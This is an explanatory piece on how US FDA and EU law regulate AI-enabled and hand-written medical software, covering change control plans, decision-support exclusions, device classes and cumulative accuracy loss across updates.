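The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices.

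A manufacturer with 510(k) clearance must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in the intended use. Premarket approval is stricter and, with some exceptions, requires a supplement for every change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Neither test depends on whether the software uses machine learning. A company would almost certainly need a new submission to double the maximum dose in a hand-written insulin rule, but it only has to document a change to the screen font, whether the dose comes from a rule or a neural network.

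Rules still have a practical advantage because people can edit one part of a rule without changing the rest. A manufacturer that retrains a model has to test more widely to show that nothing important got worse.

### Predetermined change control plans

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get permission for later changes when it first submits the device. Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without a new submission.

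In a January 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that section 515C covers all types of device and that plans are optional. A manufacturer could therefore propose a plan for edits to a hand-written rule too. The detailed advice for AI is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which came out in August 2025 and replaced the December 2024 version. It isn't legally binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize the three parts of a plan:

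- The *description of modifications* lists specific changes. It states how often they may happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will apply everywhere or only to certain hospitals or patients.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the passing marks in advance and says when to return to an earlier version.
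- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and together with the others, since two harmless changes can be harmful in combination.

A plan can cover both updates that people review and automatic updates, which the FDA calls continuous learning. In the 2024 version, the FDA said that automatic updates add complexity and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries for them. An exercise app's plan might allow weekly changes to the threshold for a harder level, but only between 75% and 85%.

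If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer applies the ordinary tests for whether a new submission is needed. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, it will usually need a new submission. If an update fails its performance tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the update. A manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan risks selling a device that is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

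### A ventilator model and a ventilator rule

Both versions of the guidance include a hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. A clinician reads the recommendation and programs the ventilator. The details below come from the 2024 text.

When the manufacturer first sought authorization, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan therefore allowed it to retrain the model for these patients later and to adapt the model to individual hospitals. The aim was to make recommendations more consistent for *tidal volume* (the air in each breath) and *minute volume* (the air per minute). The example gives the target as "±x%" without specifying x. If x were 5, the recommended tidal volume for someone who needs 400 millilitres might range from 380 to 420.

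In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model on data from new patients and tests it with the planned methods, including checks on patient outcomes and harm from inaccurate settings. The model passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling and releases the new version only at the hospitals it applies to, without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer makes the same planned change but has to use a different *reference standard*, the benchmark for deciding whether a recommendation is right. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change, because it did not use the method the FDA had agreed to for proving that the update was safe.

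Regulators would ask much the same questions about a hand-written rule. Suppose the software recommends breaths of 6 millilitres of air per kilogram of predicted body weight, and the manufacturer wants to use 7 for patients with one disorder. For someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg, each recommended breath would rise from 420 to 490 millilitres. That could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer would probably need a new submission or an authorized plan. The plan could leave out retraining, but it would still need evidence that the larger breaths were safe for those patients.

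### Few plans and mostly locked models

Most AI-enabled devices have no predetermined change control plan, although the reported share varies between studies. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study that found plans for 43 of 794 devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025.

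These figures can't all be right, because 28 devices in 2024 and 22 in 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that the first study found over three years. Poor records may be part of the reason, since the radiology study found that the FDA's public database didn't match the summaries of individual devices for 9 of 34 devices. The same study counted 170 devices with plans across all specialties, including some devices that don't use AI.

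None of these studies identifies an authorized device whose model retrains itself on patients' data without human review. Healthcare Dive, covering the December 2024 guidance, described the AI devices then on the market as locked. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) reported that this was still generally true.

Software described as "locked" can still adapt a good deal. The iLet bionic pancreas, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, keeps adapting its doses to the user. Its method of adapting stays fixed, so the FDA could review that method and the dose limits beforehand, much as it would review a rule.

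### Decision support that a clinician can review

Some software needs no FDA review because the law doesn't count it as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support that meets four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
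2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

None of the criteria depends on whether people wrote the software's instructions or an algorithm learned them. For software to meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers state its purpose and inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. Faruq and Deoras mention machine learning as one approach such a description might cover. However, the law firm Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't directly explained how AI products can meet the criteria.

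A short rule has an advantage over a neural network because the developer can print all of it. A description of a network's training data and test results doesn't explain to a clinician why the network recommended a drug for a particular patient. The FDA's guidance is lenient toward learned software on this point, and the experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume that such information helps them catch errors.

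The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, relaxed the requirement that software offer a list of options even when only one makes medical sense. The FDA still considers a single recommendation outside the third criterion, but it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

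The FDA also moved urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Its reasoning is that people rely more on automated advice when they have no time to check it. The examples in Faruq and Deoras's slides show how much the use matters:

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | A clinician can review the single result |
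| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device | The decision is urgent |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | A clinician can review the single recommendation |
| Uses a scoring algorithm and a radiologist's report to decide whether a stroke patient should get a drug | Regulates it as a device | It gives a specific, urgent instruction |
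| Calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose | Regulates it as a device | The user is a patient and the decision is urgent |

The stroke score would still be a device even if it consisted of five lines that any doctor could follow. The antibiotic software could use a learned model and avoid enforcement if it met the other criteria. Its developers could then retrain the model, or rewrite a rule if the software used rules instead, without asking the FDA each time.

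Software for patients can't use this exclusion, because the third criterion requires a health professional. The FDA's other digital health policies still apply to it, and under some of them the agency doesn't enforce device requirements for certain low-risk apps. A separate exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. A learned program that sends walking messages for general fitness, like the one in the Fitbit trial, could therefore avoid device review, while a one-line insulin rule for patients could not.

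### Rules under the EU's AI Act and device law

Some fixed rules have a clearer advantage under the EU's AI Act. Recital 12 says the definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people, so the exercise app's table would probably fall outside the Act.

However, a system can count as AI even if people wrote all of its rules. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which developers encoded doctors' knowledge and the software drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. MYCIN, a 1970s program that used several hundred hand-written rules to advise on infections, worked roughly this way. The distinction between AI and other software depends on whether the software infers a conclusion or merely carries out an instruction, which will be hard to decide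 when a system has many rules that use one another's results.

A rule outside the AI Act must still comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation if its purpose is medical. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the regulation requires clinical evaluation, conformity assessment, and monitoring after release. It also requires software to be repeatable and reliable in line with its intended use. A locked model, like a rule, can meet that requirement, but software that retrains itself or draws actions at random would need a more careful justification.

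A device's class depends on its purpose and the harm it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so an independent organization called a *notified body* has to assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices that both measure the patient and largely determine the treatment, such as closed-loop systems, are in class III. An automated insulin pump is in the same class whether it uses a published formula or a neural network.

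If a device counts as AI and needs review by a notified body, the AI Act adds duties in areas such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers can't rely on the dates in the original text.

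EU law is also less clear about changes than US law is. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, and device law has no directly equivalent concept. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. The reform would add change control plans to device law, but they would help only with changes manufacturers can foresee.

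### Small losses that add up

A manufacturer that compares each version only with the one before can follow an approved procedure at every update and still end up with a much worse product.

Suppose a model detects 90% of people who have a condition, and the manufacturer may release any update whose detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the last version's. Each update loses 1.5 points:

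| Version | Detection rate | Below the last version | Below the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 88.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 87.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 85.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 84.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 82.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 | 81.0% | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |

All six updates pass, yet the model now misses 190 of every 1,000 people with the condition instead of 100. If $p_k$ is the detection rate of version $k$ and $\delta$ is the permitted loss, the manufacturer has been checking that

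$$p_k \ge p_{k-1} - \delta$$

which allows a total loss of $n\delta$ after $n$ updates. The simplest remedy is to require $p_k \ge p_0 - \delta$ as well, where $p_0$ is the original rate. Version 2 would then fail. The 2024 guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under a plan, to software for diagnosing a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, within a set margin.

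The baseline for comparison can change from one clearance to the next. Section 515C requires a manufacturer that relies on another device for its 510(k) to compare its product with that device as it was before any changes under a plan. But once an updated version has received its own clearance, later products can use it as their baseline. If the FDA accepted a 2-point loss in performance at each of five successive clearances, the total loss would be 10 points. Reviewers would see the current performance each time, but they could stop the decline only if they looked beyond the latest comparison.

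Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a poor update will pass by chance. Suppose each test has a 2.5% probability of passing an update that is too poor. If a manufacturer submits 40 such updates to independent tests, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.975^{40}$, or about 64%. Dividing the 2.5% among the 40 tests keeps the overall probability at or below 2.5%, but each test then needs roughly twice as many patients to have the same 80% chance of passing a good update.

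Manufacturers may also reuse the same test patients, and after enough attempts a model can perform well on those patients but not on others. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, to develop tests that stay reliable when manufacturers update often or reuse data. One of the project's papers, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), studies a less wasteful way to divide the permitted error among tests. When an update passes, its share becomes available for later tests.

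Old test data can also hide a decline in a model's performance on current patients. Suppose the original model detects 90% of cases in the old data but only 84% among this year's patients. An update that detects 86% of this year's cases is an improvement, although it looks worse than the original figure of 90%. The manufacturer should therefore test both versions on this year's patients.

Comparing every update with a fixed reference gives little protection if a version can fall below the reference and still pass. Afdideh and colleagues built software that makes this comparison and demonstrated it on sepsis prediction. The original model had a detection rate of 0.723, which fell to 0.702 after they deliberately contaminated the training data. That was above the minimum of 0.66, but the drop of 0.021 exceeded the permitted 0.015, so the software sent the update for clinical review. It then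 approved the next version at 0.697, even further below the reference.

Reports of harm are unlikely to reveal a slow decline in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues point out that such a decline isn't a reportable event in the FDA's database, which collects individual incidents. Hand-written rules can also deteriorate gradually. Five successive 5% increases in a dose limit raise it by 28%, but someone who reviews only the latest edit will see a 5% increase.
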